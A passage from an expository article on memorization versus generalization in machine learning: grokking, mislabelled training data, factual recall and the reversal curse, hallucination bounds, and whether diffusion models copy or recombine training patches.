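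"Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency" trained networks on random answers, which they could only memorize, to measure how large the weights must be to store a table. The weight norm needed for a given level of confidence rose with the number of training examples, but stayed the same in networks that used the algorithm.

The theory also predicts that if a network has learned the algorithm and then continues training on a small enough part of the table, it will go back to memorizing. The researchers observed this and called it ungrokking. Held-out accuracy fell sharply once the remaining data dropped below a certain size and, as the theory predicts, that size did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. The researchers also looked for networks that settle on a mixture of both circuits when the two are nearly equally efficient. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did so, a result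 the theory allows but does not require.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the run in which Power and colleagues needed nearly a million steps did not use it. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent may itself favour more efficient solutions. The starting weights matter too. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) studied how training and test loss vary with the overall size of the weights, and used the results to produce grokking on images, language and molecules and to eliminate it on arithmetic tables.

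### Model size and the race to memorize

Whether a network memorizes first also depends on its size. Song and Ye found that networks large enough to store the whole training table sometimes generalized without delay. To compare the speed of generalization and memorization, they counted the passes each model size needed to reach 99 percent accuracy on held-out division problems, and the passes it needed to learn 99 percent of an equally large set of random answers.

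The time needed to memorize the table and the time needed to learn the rule both fell as models grew, but memorization time fell faster. The smallest models learned neither the table nor the rule within the time allowed. Somewhat larger models found the rule before they could have memorized the table, so they generalized without delay. Still larger models memorized the table before finding the rule, so they grokked.

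The researchers compared ten prime moduli from 97 to 139. The model size at which the two times crossed correlated closely with the size at which grokking began (rank correlation 0.988) but was typically about 48 percent too high, so comparing the two times explains the trend better than the exact boundary. A larger modulus means more answers to memorize, and the fitted curves implied that no model of any size would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. None did at 193, 197 or 199, but there were five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191.

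### Networks trained on wrong answers

A network can store a table and an algorithm at the same time. If some of its training answers are wrong, it can fit them only by memorizing them, because the algorithm never produces them. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained two-layer networks on half of a modular addition table after replacing 35 percent of the training answers with random ones. Without weight decay, a network learned the wrong answers and still got nearly all held-out sums right.

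The network used different units to add and to recall the wrong answers it had memorized. Some units had weights that rose and fell in regular waves, as the angle method requires, and others had irregular weights. Removing the irregular units stopped the network from recalling the wrong answers but left it able to add, while removing the regular units had the opposite effect. Suitable weight decay eliminated almost all the irregular units during training, and the network then gave the correct sum even for examples whose training answer was wrong.

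In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found a much closer connection in deeper networks. They trained small transformers on 40,000 ordinary four-digit additions, 5 percent of which had wrong answers. Each wrong answer differed from the correct one in every digit, so adding could not produce any part of it. A second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer from the facts, a model must first work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and then recall that Drew has a crush on Helen. A small share of the training answers for this task were also wrong.

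The models memorized the wrong answers and remained nearly perfect on new questions, but they generalized before they memorized, the opposite order to grokking. By step 4,000, the addition model gave the correct first digit for almost all the mislabelled sums, although it had been trained only on wrong answers to them. It started switching to the wrong answers only after step 5,000. Even then, in about half of these cases, it calculated the correct digit partway through the network before later layers replaced it.

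Du and colleagues estimated which connections each ability relied on and found that the memorizing circuit often contained the general one. This overlap is weaker evidence for addition, where the memorizing circuit included so many connections that it would have shared some with almost any other circuit. Better evidence comes from the second task, where erasing the information identifying Drew from the model's intermediate calculations made the model worse at producing both correct answers and memorized wrong ones, though the effect on the wrong ones was smaller. In principle, the model could have linked each wrong answer directly to its question without using Drew.

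Removing the entire memorizing circuit from such a model would therefore destroy its general ability too, but a more selective change can work. One training example wrongly gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. Memorizing this error reduced one influential unit's response to that sum from 2.07 to 0.18, but the unit's overall pattern of responses stayed much the same. The researchers then restored the responses that units in the later layers had given before memorization. The model lost much of its ability to recall the wrong answers, and its accuracy on new sums was 100 percent. This repair required a copy of the model that had learned to add but had not yet memorized the errors.

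Depth may explain why the two experiments differ. A network with a single hidden layer has no later layer that could change a finished sum, so it may have to store exceptions in separate units. But the share of wrong answers also differed greatly, and neither study isolates the cause.

### From arithmetic tables to language models

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used the curvature of the loss to try to separate memorization from general abilities in the weights of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The loss on a memorized passage tends to rise steeply when certain weights change, but those weights differ from one passage to the next. Suppose each of 100 passages has its own direction of weight change, with a curvature of 50 for that passage and 0 for the rest. The average curvature in each of these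 directions is only 0.5, whereas a direction that matters moderately to every passage, with a curvature of 5 for each, averages 5.

The researchers therefore removed the parts of the weights with the lowest average curvature. The model then recited far less of its training text, including passages they had not targeted. It largely kept its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions about a text supplied with the prompt, but it became consistently worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without such a text.

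The damage to arithmetic doesn't show that the model had memorized its sums. Low average curvature indicates that few training texts use a part of the network, and a perfect algorithm for adding would also have low average curvature if it were active only for sums. Merullo and colleagues likewise attribute the damage to specialized directions in the weights, whether or not the model had memorized the particular problems. Their method separates widely used parts of the network from narrowly used ones, which only partly matches the difference between rules and stored examples.

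Modular addition is also unusually simple. Varma and colleagues argue that grokking is sudden because there is no intermediate solution between the table and the algorithm. A language model needs spelling, grammar, arithmetic and many other skills, and it can learn each at a different speed. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to analyse one small network, and their progress measures apply only to that network's task.

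Much of what a language model memorizes, such as the wording of a particular news report, also has no algorithm that could replace it the way one method for adding can replace thousands of stored sums. Eichin and colleagues found that in the Pythia models, weight decay and updates from other training text tended to work against memorized passages that occurred more than five times, which suggests that the models kept these passages because repetition restored them. This effect was weaker for memorized passages that occurred five times or fewer.

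## Birth dates and capitals: whether knowing a fact is memorization

A model that can add doesn't need to store sums, but no rule gives a particular person's birth date. In the invented biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li used to study factual knowledge, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996. They drew each birth date at random from 67,200 possibilities, so a date takes about 16 bits to encode, and knowing English doesn't reduce this. A model that reliably states such dates must have retained them. It might also say that Anya was 23 at the start of 2020, which appears nowhere in her biography. To do so, it needs to know her birth date and how to subtract, but it doesn't need to have retained the sentence that gave the date.

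Capitals can't be derived either, since nothing about Australia implies that its capital is Canberra. But thousands of documents mention that fact, so under the removal definition it is hardly memorized, whereas a birth date found in a single obituary is memorized.

### Why rare examples have to be memorized

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that some data can't be learned accurately without memorization. He considered classifiers, programs that assign labels such as "bird" to photographs. Real datasets tend to have a long tail, meaning a few kinds of example are common and many are rare. If a photograph is the only one of its kind and the others give no clue to its label, a classifier can get it right only by memorizing the label.

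Whether memorizing a one-off example is useful depends on how common its kind is outside the training data, and a single example can't reveal that. Suppose a classifier trains on 1,000 photographs. Common kinds make up 80 percent of all photographs, 100 uncommon kinds evenly split another 10 percent, and 10,000 extremely rare kinds evenly split the last 10 percent. On average, about 37 uncommon kinds and 99 extremely rare kinds will appear exactly once in the training data. Memorizing the 37 uncommon ones allows the classifier to label another 3.7 percent of new photographs correctly, while memorizing the other 99 adds only 0.1 percent. But the training data doesn't distinguish the 37 from the 99, so the classifier must memorize all 136 or lose nearly 4 percentage points of accuracy.

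Feldman's theorem makes this exact:

*extra error ≥ τ × (number of one-off examples the classifier gets wrong)*

Here τ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared once, and the extra error is measured against the best possible classifier. In his example there are 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds, and the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 percent of the training examples are the only ones of their kind. With ten equally common labels, the best possible error rate is about 15 percent, and a classifier that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher. The same reasoning applies to some mislabelled examples, because a classifier can't tell a rare example with a wrong label from one with a correct label.

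Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on images. To apply the removal definition, they trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70 percent of a dataset. For about 32 percent of ImageNet images, training on the image raised the chance of labelling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of these images from the training set reduced accuracy on new images by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing a random set of the same size. The difference is modest, but it is surprising that these images helped more than randomly chosen ones, since they included outliers and mislabelled pictures.

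Pairs of images provide better evidence. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training image clearly improved accuracy on a particular test image, and in most pairs the two images looked alike. The pairs included 1,462 test images, 1,298 of which depended this strongly on only one training image. But those 1,462 were under 3 percent of the test set, so most memorized images had no such visible benefit. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning*, likewise note that networks tend to memorize rare examples whether or not they help with any test example. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extended the tests to language tasks. However, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far the theory's assumptions fit typical datasets.

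The theorem covers only labels. If we treat a name as the example and a birth date as its label, a model must store obscure people's birth dates to answer questions about them, but it doesn't have to store the wording of their obituaries. As Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, such results prove that a model holds some information about its training data without identifying which, so they can't distinguish an author's wording from the facts, which copyright doesn't protect. In 2021 Brown and colleagues proved a stronger result for a specially chosen problem, in which a model must contain almost all the information in its training data. That result depends on how the data are distributed, and only someone who already knows the distribution could extract the information.

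### Reciting a biography without knowing it

Allen-Zhu and Li showed that a model can store every sentence about a person and still be unable to answer questions about them. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city, and generated a six-sentence biography for each. They trained a small language model on all the biographies and then on questions and answers about half the people. Then they tested it on questions about the other half. It had seen only biographies of these people, so apart from lucky guesses, its correct answers had to come from those biographies.

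| Biographies in training | Correct answers (percent) |
|---|---|
| one wording, fixed order | 9.7 |
| five wordings, fixed order | 41 |
| one wording, sentences shuffled five times | 70 |
| five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6 |

When each biography appeared in only one wording, the model could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered fewer than one question in ten correctly. Using a model more than five times as large and 1,350 passes through the data didn't help. The model did best on birth dates, which always came directly after the name, but still got only 33 percent right.

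To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal representations as it processed a biography. In the model trained on one wording, a classifier could rarely identify the employer until the words just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose from about 2 percent to nearly 100. The model had apparently learned something like "the person who was born on October 2, 1996, and studied communications at MIT works at Meta", which doesn't help when a question gives only the person's name. After training on varied and shuffled biographies, classifiers could identify all six facts almost perfectly right after the person's name.

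The extra wordings added no facts, so the experiment is strong evidence that a model can store the same content in more and less usable forms. Varied biographies of some people also improved answers about others who had only one, which suggests that the model learned a general way of storing facts about people. The form also depended on when the researchers introduced the questions. When they mixed the questions into training from the start, a model with one wording per person answered 86.6 percent of questions about the other half correctly. Invented biographies are much more uniform than the web, but *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts them for its own experiments, cites evidence that small models trained on them store and use facts in a similar way to large ones.

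### The reversal curse

Varied wording doesn't help if every version puts the parts of a fact in the same order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". In one set of 30 facts the name always came before the description, and in another set of 30 it always came after. Each fact had 30 paraphrases.

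When descriptions came first in training, GPT-3 could name the person from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but it could give the description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. When names came first, it gave the right description from the name 50 percent of the time, but never the right name from the description. It assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Models could reverse a fact if it was in the prompt, so they could make the necessary inference.

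The way training works helps explain this. When a sentence begins with the name, the algorithm adjusts the model to predict the description from the name, never the reverse. Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. This evidence is weaker, because they didn't know how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data.

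However, a model should not reverse every sentence. "Anya is a student" doesn't make Anya the likely answer to "Name a student". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the task by pairs of inverse relations, such as "parent of" and "child of".

Later work supports the explanation based on word order. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, improved reversal by also training models on text with its word order reversed, keeping names intact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled data to rule out a failure to understand inverse relations as the cause, and found that training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in both directions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language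 Models via Identity Bridge*, raised a 1-billion-parameter model's success rate from near zero to 50 percent by changing its training data. They dispute that the curse is an inherent limit of models that predict one token at a time.

A model that can recall a fact in both directions may have stored it separately for each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods in which models fill in missing words anywhere in a sentence. These methods helped with reversal only when training explicitly required the model to predict the entity that answers the reversed question. The models' internal representations looked more like two separate entries than one shared fact.

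### What newer models know

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it after reading the preceding passage from the original article. To count the fact as known, they also required the model to correctly answer four differently worded questions without the passage, two in the original direction and two reversed.

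GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of them. Rarity mattered much more for recall than for encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of facts from the least-read pages and 99.5 percent from the most-read. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3 percent of those from the least-read pages and 84.6 percent of those from the most-read.

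The reversal curse was much milder than in 2023. On facts it had encoded, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9 percent of questions in the original direction and 74 percent of reversed ones, and reasoning before answering cut the gap from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice tests, models did no worse on reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and sometimes fail to retrieve it. That fits the results, but a model can pick the right name from four options using a weaker association than it needs to produce the name unaided. Wikipedia's subjects also appear in many other documents, so the models may have been trained on many of the facts in both orders. Berglund and colleagues excluded that possibility by using invented facts.

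Rephrasing a question made no significant difference in any of Calderon and colleagues' 104 statistical comparisons. So the failure that Allen-Zhu and Li produced with a single wording doesn't seem to be a major problem for leading models on facts of this kind, presumably because the web states such facts in many different ways, unlike the single biographies.

### Facts seen once and false answers

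In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and the paper links how often they occur to the number of facts that appear only once in the training data.

The link is an estimate that Alan Turing devised. The share of examples in a random sample that are the only ones of their kind is roughly the probability that the next example will be of a kind not yet seen. In the photograph example, 136 of 1,000 were the only ones of their kind, and the share of new photographs from kinds missing from the training data would also be 13.6 percent. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthdays appear there only once,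 about a fifth of new birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays never appear there. The model cannot work out these dates from the training data, and a random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365.

For facts with no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability of at least 99 percent,

*error rate ≥ share seen once − 2 ÷ (wrong answers available) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − miscalibration*

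where *N* is the number of training examples. Miscalibration is the gap between how often the model gives answers it rates as likely and how often those answers occur in the training data. If *N* is 100 million, a fifth of the birthdays occur once and miscalibration is zero, the error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18 percent.

The bound holds even for a model that remembers every fact it saw only once, because those facts serve only to estimate how many others are missing from the training data. It concerns base models, which pretraining tends to make well calibrated. A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but it then loses calibration in this sense. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-trained models continue to guess because most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

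According to *Innovation* (2026), the bound in an earlier version of the theorem, from 2024, becomes uninformative once the training corpus is too large relative to the number of possible unseen statements. Missing facts can't explain most of the errors that Calderon and colleagues found in GPT-5 and Gemini 3, since these models had encoded nearly all the facts in the test. The theory is more convincing for the birthdays of obscure people than for subjects with a Wikipedia page.

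### Memorized content, abstract form

One way to resolve the tension is to call a known fact memorized in content but abstract in form. Anya's birth date takes the same 16 bits however the model expresses it, and the model could not have worked them out. The form can still leave out details of the source sentences, as it did when the name alone was enough to retrieve all six facts. A model can also have the content without the abstract form, or the reverse. The model trained on single biographies had the dates but couldn't use them to answer questions, while a model that invents a birthday in the correct format has learned what birthdays look like without having the date.

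A model doesn't need to store every fact about a person separately. In the invented biographies, the employer's headquarters determined the work city, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models tended to link the city to the employer instead of the person. A model that stores Anya's employer and the location of Meta's headquarters can work out which city she works in. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) makes the related argument that memorized rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of them.

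However, the stored form seems less abstract than a fact ought to be. A person who learns that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother has also learned who her son is, but a model may have to store that separately. Calderon and colleagues also found that models recall a fact more easily in contexts resembling those in which they learned it, which suggests that some details of the training text still matter. Even a fact stored in abstract form applies to far fewer cases than a rule does. A model that has learned the rule for addition can work out sums it has not stored, but knowing one person's birth date, however it is worded, doesn't help it work out anyone else's. "Abstract in form" is therefore a fair description of how leading models handle the wording of well-documented facts, but the evidence on reversal gives little reason to extend it to the relation between the two things a fact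 connects.

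## Image generators that build new pictures from training patches

A picture can be new as a whole even if all its parts come from training images. This matters for diffusion models, now the dominant type of image generator, which start with noise and remove it in many small steps to make a picture. For some simple diffusion models, researchers can predict the finished picture almost pixel by pixel from the training images and the starting noise.

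### Removing noise step by step

During training, a program adds random noise to an image, and the network estimates the original. The amount of noise ranges from a slight grain to static that hides the image completely. To generate a new image, the program starts with pure noise. The network estimates a clean image from it, the program moves every pixel a little towards that estimate, and the network makes a new estimate from the result.

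Training penalizes the squared error of the estimates. The best estimate is therefore an average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noise, weighted by how probable each one is. It also gives the direction in which to move the pixels, which researchers call the score:

*score = (estimated clean image − noisy image) ÷ noise variance*

### Why perfect training would produce only copies

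A training set contains a limited number of images, and as far as the training loss is concerned, no others exist. The estimate with the lowest possible loss is therefore a weighted average of training images:

*weight of a training image = its closeness to the noisy image ÷ total closeness of all training images*

*closeness = exp(−distance<sup>2</sup> ÷ (2 × noise variance))*

An exemplar model does much the same when it compares a new item with its stored examples. But the image generator repeats the comparison at every step as the noise decreases, which shifts the weight towards one image. Suppose there are two training images of one pixel each, black (−1) and white (+1), and the noisy pixel has the value 0.2. The white image has a weight of 0.60 when the noise variance is 1, 0.83 when it is 0.25, and more than 0.9999 when it is 0.04. The pixel also moves towards white during these steps,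 which raises the white image's weight further. By the last step, one training image has practically all the weight, and the output is a copy of it.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, contrast diffusion models with image classifiers. A classifier can fit every training label and still generalize, but a diffusion model that solved its training task perfectly could not make new pictures. Real diffusion models make new pictures, so they must fall short of the perfect solution. Most ways of falling short would produce incoherent pictures, so a good explanation also has to account for why the pictures make sense.

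### Matching each patch separately

Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, found an explanation in the design of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. This design has two consequences. The estimate for a pixel depends only on a limited neighbourhood around it, and the network treats all positions alike, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best score that any network with these two limits could compute:

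*score at a pixel = Σ weight of patch × (centre pixel of patch − current pixel) ÷ noise variance*

The sum includes every patch of the right size, from every position in every training image. (This version leaves out a factor that shrinks the images as noise is added.) A patch's weight depends on how closely it matches the pixel's neighbourhood, just as the weight of a whole training image did before. Each neighbourhood has its own weights, so one corner of the picture can move towards a patch from one training image while the opposite corner moves towards a patch from another.

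The network needs both limits to place patches from different training images anywhere in a new picture. If it treated all positions alike but used the whole picture at once, it could produce only shifted copies of training images. It could mix training images if it used only local neighbourhoods but took their positions into account, but then an ear in the top left corner would have to come from the top left corner of a training image.

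Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has two training images, one entirely black and one entirely white. The table shows a smaller version, with a row of six pixels whose ends join up, neighbourhoods of three pixels, and a noise variance of 1. Each pixel's estimate is then the hyperbolic tangent of the sum of the values in its neighbourhood.

| Pixel | Noisy value | Sum of neighbourhood | Estimate | Final colour |
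|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.92 | white |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.80 | white |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.72 | black |
| 4 | −1.1 | −1.9 | −0.96 | black |
| 5 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −0.89 | black |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.54 | white |

The result is half white and half black, unlike either training image. A network that took the whole row as input would add up all six values, get −0.3, and turn every pixel black. With neighbourhoods of three pixels, a finished row is stable if every pixel has at least one neighbour of its own colour. Twenty rows of six pixels and 324 rows of twelve meet this condition, although there are only two training images.

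The example also shows that "copying patches" is a slightly loose description. Pixels 2, 3 and 4 end up white, black and black, a combination that neither training image contains. Kamb and Ganguli prove that, if the process settles, each finished pixel exactly equals the centre of a training patch. The pixels around it only have to resemble that patch more than any other training patch.

### How well the formula predicts real networks

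To test the formula, Kamb and Ganguli gave it and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures. They used four collections of small images: handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and celebrity faces. Across all combinations of network design and collection, the median *r*<sup>2</sup> ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The best match on each collection had a median of at least 0.94.

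The formula takes only the neighbourhood size from the network. Kamb and Ganguli found that this size shrinks as generation proceeds, to less than about five pixels near the end, and they set the patch size to match. One adjustable number per stage is far too little to explain agreement across thousands of pixel values.

The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs, and the formula drew similar ones from the same noise. Late in generation, areas more than a few pixels apart develop independently, so nothing ensures that the trousers have the right number of legs. This is strong evidence for the account, because a theory that only described what good pictures have in common would not predict which pictures have errors.

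The close match between the formula's results and a network's output is weaker evidence about what happens inside the network. For each pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture, the formula may require comparing up to 51 million training patches (50,000 images with 1,024 positions each). A trained network doesn't store such a list, and Kamb and Ganguli derived their formula from the two limits without examining a network's internals. The network may produce its output in some way other than looking up patches.

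The account also covers only networks built entirely from convolutions. Many image generators add attention, which lets distant parts of a picture affect each other directly. On 100 pictures from a CIFAR-10 network with attention, the patch formula's median *r*<sup>2</sup> fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that copies whole images. The most common result was a picture that resembled the predicted patchwork but had a recognizable object against a smoother background. Patches therefore explain a good deal about these networks, but not how they produce coherent objects.

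### Generalization first, copying later

A separate line of research, which also includes networks with attention, examines how copying depends on the number of training images and the length of training. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of convolutional networks on non-overlapping sets of celebrity photographs, then gave both networks the same starting noise. With up to 100 training images each, the networks produced near-copies of their own training images. With 100,000 each, the two networks produced pictures that were nearly identical to each other and did not resemble photographs in either training set.

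This is a demanding version of the removal test because it replaces every training example at once. It shows that the pictures hardly depended on which photographs the networks had seen. The patch account could still be right, because two sets of 100,000 faces probably contain very similar patches of cheek and hair. Kadkhodaie and colleagues give a different account, in which a network breaks a noisy image into wave-like patterns that follow the image's contours, keeps the strong ones and suppresses the rest.

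The length of training also affects whether a network copies its training pictures. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its distance from the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance from the second nearest. The quality of the pictures stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs there were. Copies began to appear after roughly 300 steps per photograph. The network therefore makes good new pictures for about 200,000 steps before copies appear if it trains on 1,000 photographs, and for about 2.9 million steps if it trains on 10,000.

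Larger training sets delay copying even when networks see each photograph just as often as they would in a smaller set. Bonnaire and colleagues showed this by using the whole training set at every step. They attribute the delay to the shape of the perfect solution, which changes sharply around each training image when there is little noise. Networks learn smooth functions first, and a smooth version of this solution is close to the solution for faces in general.

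Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, found the same proportional delay in networks with attention, including one of about 500 million parameters, the image generator Stable Diffusion, and a diffusion model that writes text by filling in masked characters. After 262,144 steps on CIFAR-10 photographs, 1 percent of the large network's pictures were copies when it had 16,384 training images, and up to 100 percent were copies when it had fewer. Favero and colleagues also repeated the experiment with separate sets of faces, using 2,048 in each. Early in training, the two networks made nearly identical pictures, but the pictures diverged as each network began to copy its own set.

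Diffusion models generalize before they memorize, which is the opposite of grokking in modular addition, where networks memorized the table before they learned the algorithm. The algorithm also gave the right answers on the training data, so a network could end up with it. A diffusion model's training loss is lowest when the model copies its training images, so training a large enough network for long enough moves it away from the general solution.

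Marion and Wu consider the absence of copying in large models largely explained, because memorizing a huge dataset would take longer than any practical training run. They think researchers should now study what models learn before they start memorizing. One difficulty is that a standard measure of picture quality, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, does not reveal copying, though the loss on held-out images can. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, this measure gave nearly the same result with training images as with held-out images, even as the network went from generating new pictures to generating copies.

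Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, measure memorization by how much a generated picture reveals about which training set its model used. They trained networks of four sizes on 10 to 100,000 ImageNet photographs. Copying faded gradually, over more than a tenfold increase in the number of photographs, and larger networks needed more photographs before they stopped copying. Just past this transition, the pictures were new but blurred, so a model that doesn't copy has not necessarily learned its subject well.

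### Pictures that depend on no single training image

Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, applied the removal test to individual pictures. They wanted to know how much each picture would change if any one training image were removed, but retraining a model for every image would have taken far too much computation.

The researchers instead built generators that average the estimates of several smaller models, each trained on its own selection of the training images. Suppose there are four models and six images, and each image goes to a different pair of models. To remove the influence of an image that went to models 1 and 2, the researchers switch off those two. Every other image went to model 3, model 4 or both, so it still has some influence. Twenty models would be enough for 184,756 images if each image went to a different set of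 10.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 of these generators on between 256 and 162,770 images. They measured the largest change that removing any one training image made to a generated picture, both in its pixels and in its content as measured by another network. This change tended to be smaller for generators trained on more images. The same was true when they removed all photographs of one person or all works by one artist. It also held when they always removed about 1/96 of the data, so the smaller share that each image makes up in a larger set does not fully explain the effect.

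One generator trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture whose nearest match was a landscape by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's works from the training set left the picture largely unchanged, so the resemblance was not evidence that the picture came from his work.

The word "often" in the paper's title is accurate only if a small change counts as no change. Just 14 of 3,731 generated black-and-white digits stayed exactly the same whichever training image the researchers removed. Averaging several models may also blur details that a single model would reproduce. To check for such problems, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary models on up to 1,024 handwritten digits each. More data again made pictures less attributable, and the same happened with pictures of clothing, but both kinds of image are much simpler than photographs or paintings. Dai and Gifford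 accept that commercial generators still produce near-copies, at a rate of around one in a million. Their experiments with text prompts used faces, so the result for artists does not extend to requests to imitate a named artist.

The finding also concerns single images, people and artists, but groups of images can still have a measurable effect. *GUDA* (2026) estimates the influence of a whole style or category by making a trained model unlearn it. In *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025) look for sources at a smaller scale by comparing patches of a generated picture with patches of training images. Similarity alone can't establish that the source was necessary, as the Jones landscape illustrates.

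A picture that depends on no single training image may still consist entirely of copied parts. If the example with six pixels had 1,000 black and 1,000 white training images, removing one would change almost nothing, yet every generated pixel would still have the colour of a training pixel. Similarly, a language model can still recite the famous line from *Romeo and Juliet* after any one document is removed from its training data, because many other documents contain it. Dai and Gifford suspect that attribution fails because many training images contain the same features. Their result is therefore weak evidence that nothing in the pictures was memorized, though it is good evidence that most of them can't be traced to one source.

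### Old patches and old words

Purely convolutional diffusion models can accurately be described as memorizing at the scale of pixels and generalizing at the scale of whole pictures. In Kamb and Ganguli's account, every finished pixel comes from a training image and only the arrangement is new. But the arrangement is what makes a picture, and networks with no training images in common produce nearly the same one.

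The larger and rarer a memorized patch is, the closer reusing it comes to copying. Each pixel in a digital photograph has one of about 17 million possible colours, and nobody regards reusing a colour as copying, but a patch as large as the picture is a copy. Reusing a patch that contains a painter's signature is much closer to copying than reusing a patch of plain sky, which appears in thousands of images and takes few bits to describe.

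A picture built from training patches can be new in the same way as a sentence, since almost every new sentence consists of old words. But a writer also makes distant words agree. In "The key to the cabinets are missing", every run of three words is normal English, but the sentence is wrong because the verb should agree with "key". Similarly, in a picture of trousers with three legs, each small patch can look normal although the whole is wrong. A purely convolutional network is like a writer who can see only a few words at a time, so it generalizes only as far as it can make neighbouring parts fit.

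Networks with attention do better than this, and patches are probably the wrong unit for describing how. In *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), Favero proposes that diffusion models combine small features into larger ones, much as a grammar combines words into phrases and sentences. Experiments with images and text confirmed the theory's prediction of an abrupt change during generation. This supports the idea that pictures have such a structure, but it does not identify the features a particular network uses. A network that has learned a general feature such as "wheel", without the details of any one photograph, has an abstraction and not just copied patches.

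## Pictures and prose in the manner of a named artist or author

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a modern harbour "in the style of Van Gogh". The result shows container ships, which didn't exist in his lifetime, under a swirling sky in thick strokes of blue and yellow. It reproduces none of his paintings. Yet the request would probably fail if the training data had contained no Van Goghs, because how he handled paint can't be inferred from other people's pictures.

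A style is a set of features that an artist's works share and that can appear in a new work with different content, so it passes one test of abstraction, working on new subjects, almost by definition. But it may fail the removal test, depending on what researchers remove. Removing one painting from the training data would hardly change the harbour picture, but removing all of Van Gogh's work might end the model's ability to imitate him. Dai and Gifford's test with Thomas Jones's works doesn't settle this, because nobody had asked their generator to imitate Jones.

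### Measuring the style of a picture

To study imitation, researchers need a measure of style that ignores subject matter. An early study, *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022), searched generated images for objects copied from training images and set style aside as "highly subjective". *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) adopted a working definition of style as the overall characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or movement, such as its colours, brushwork and composition.

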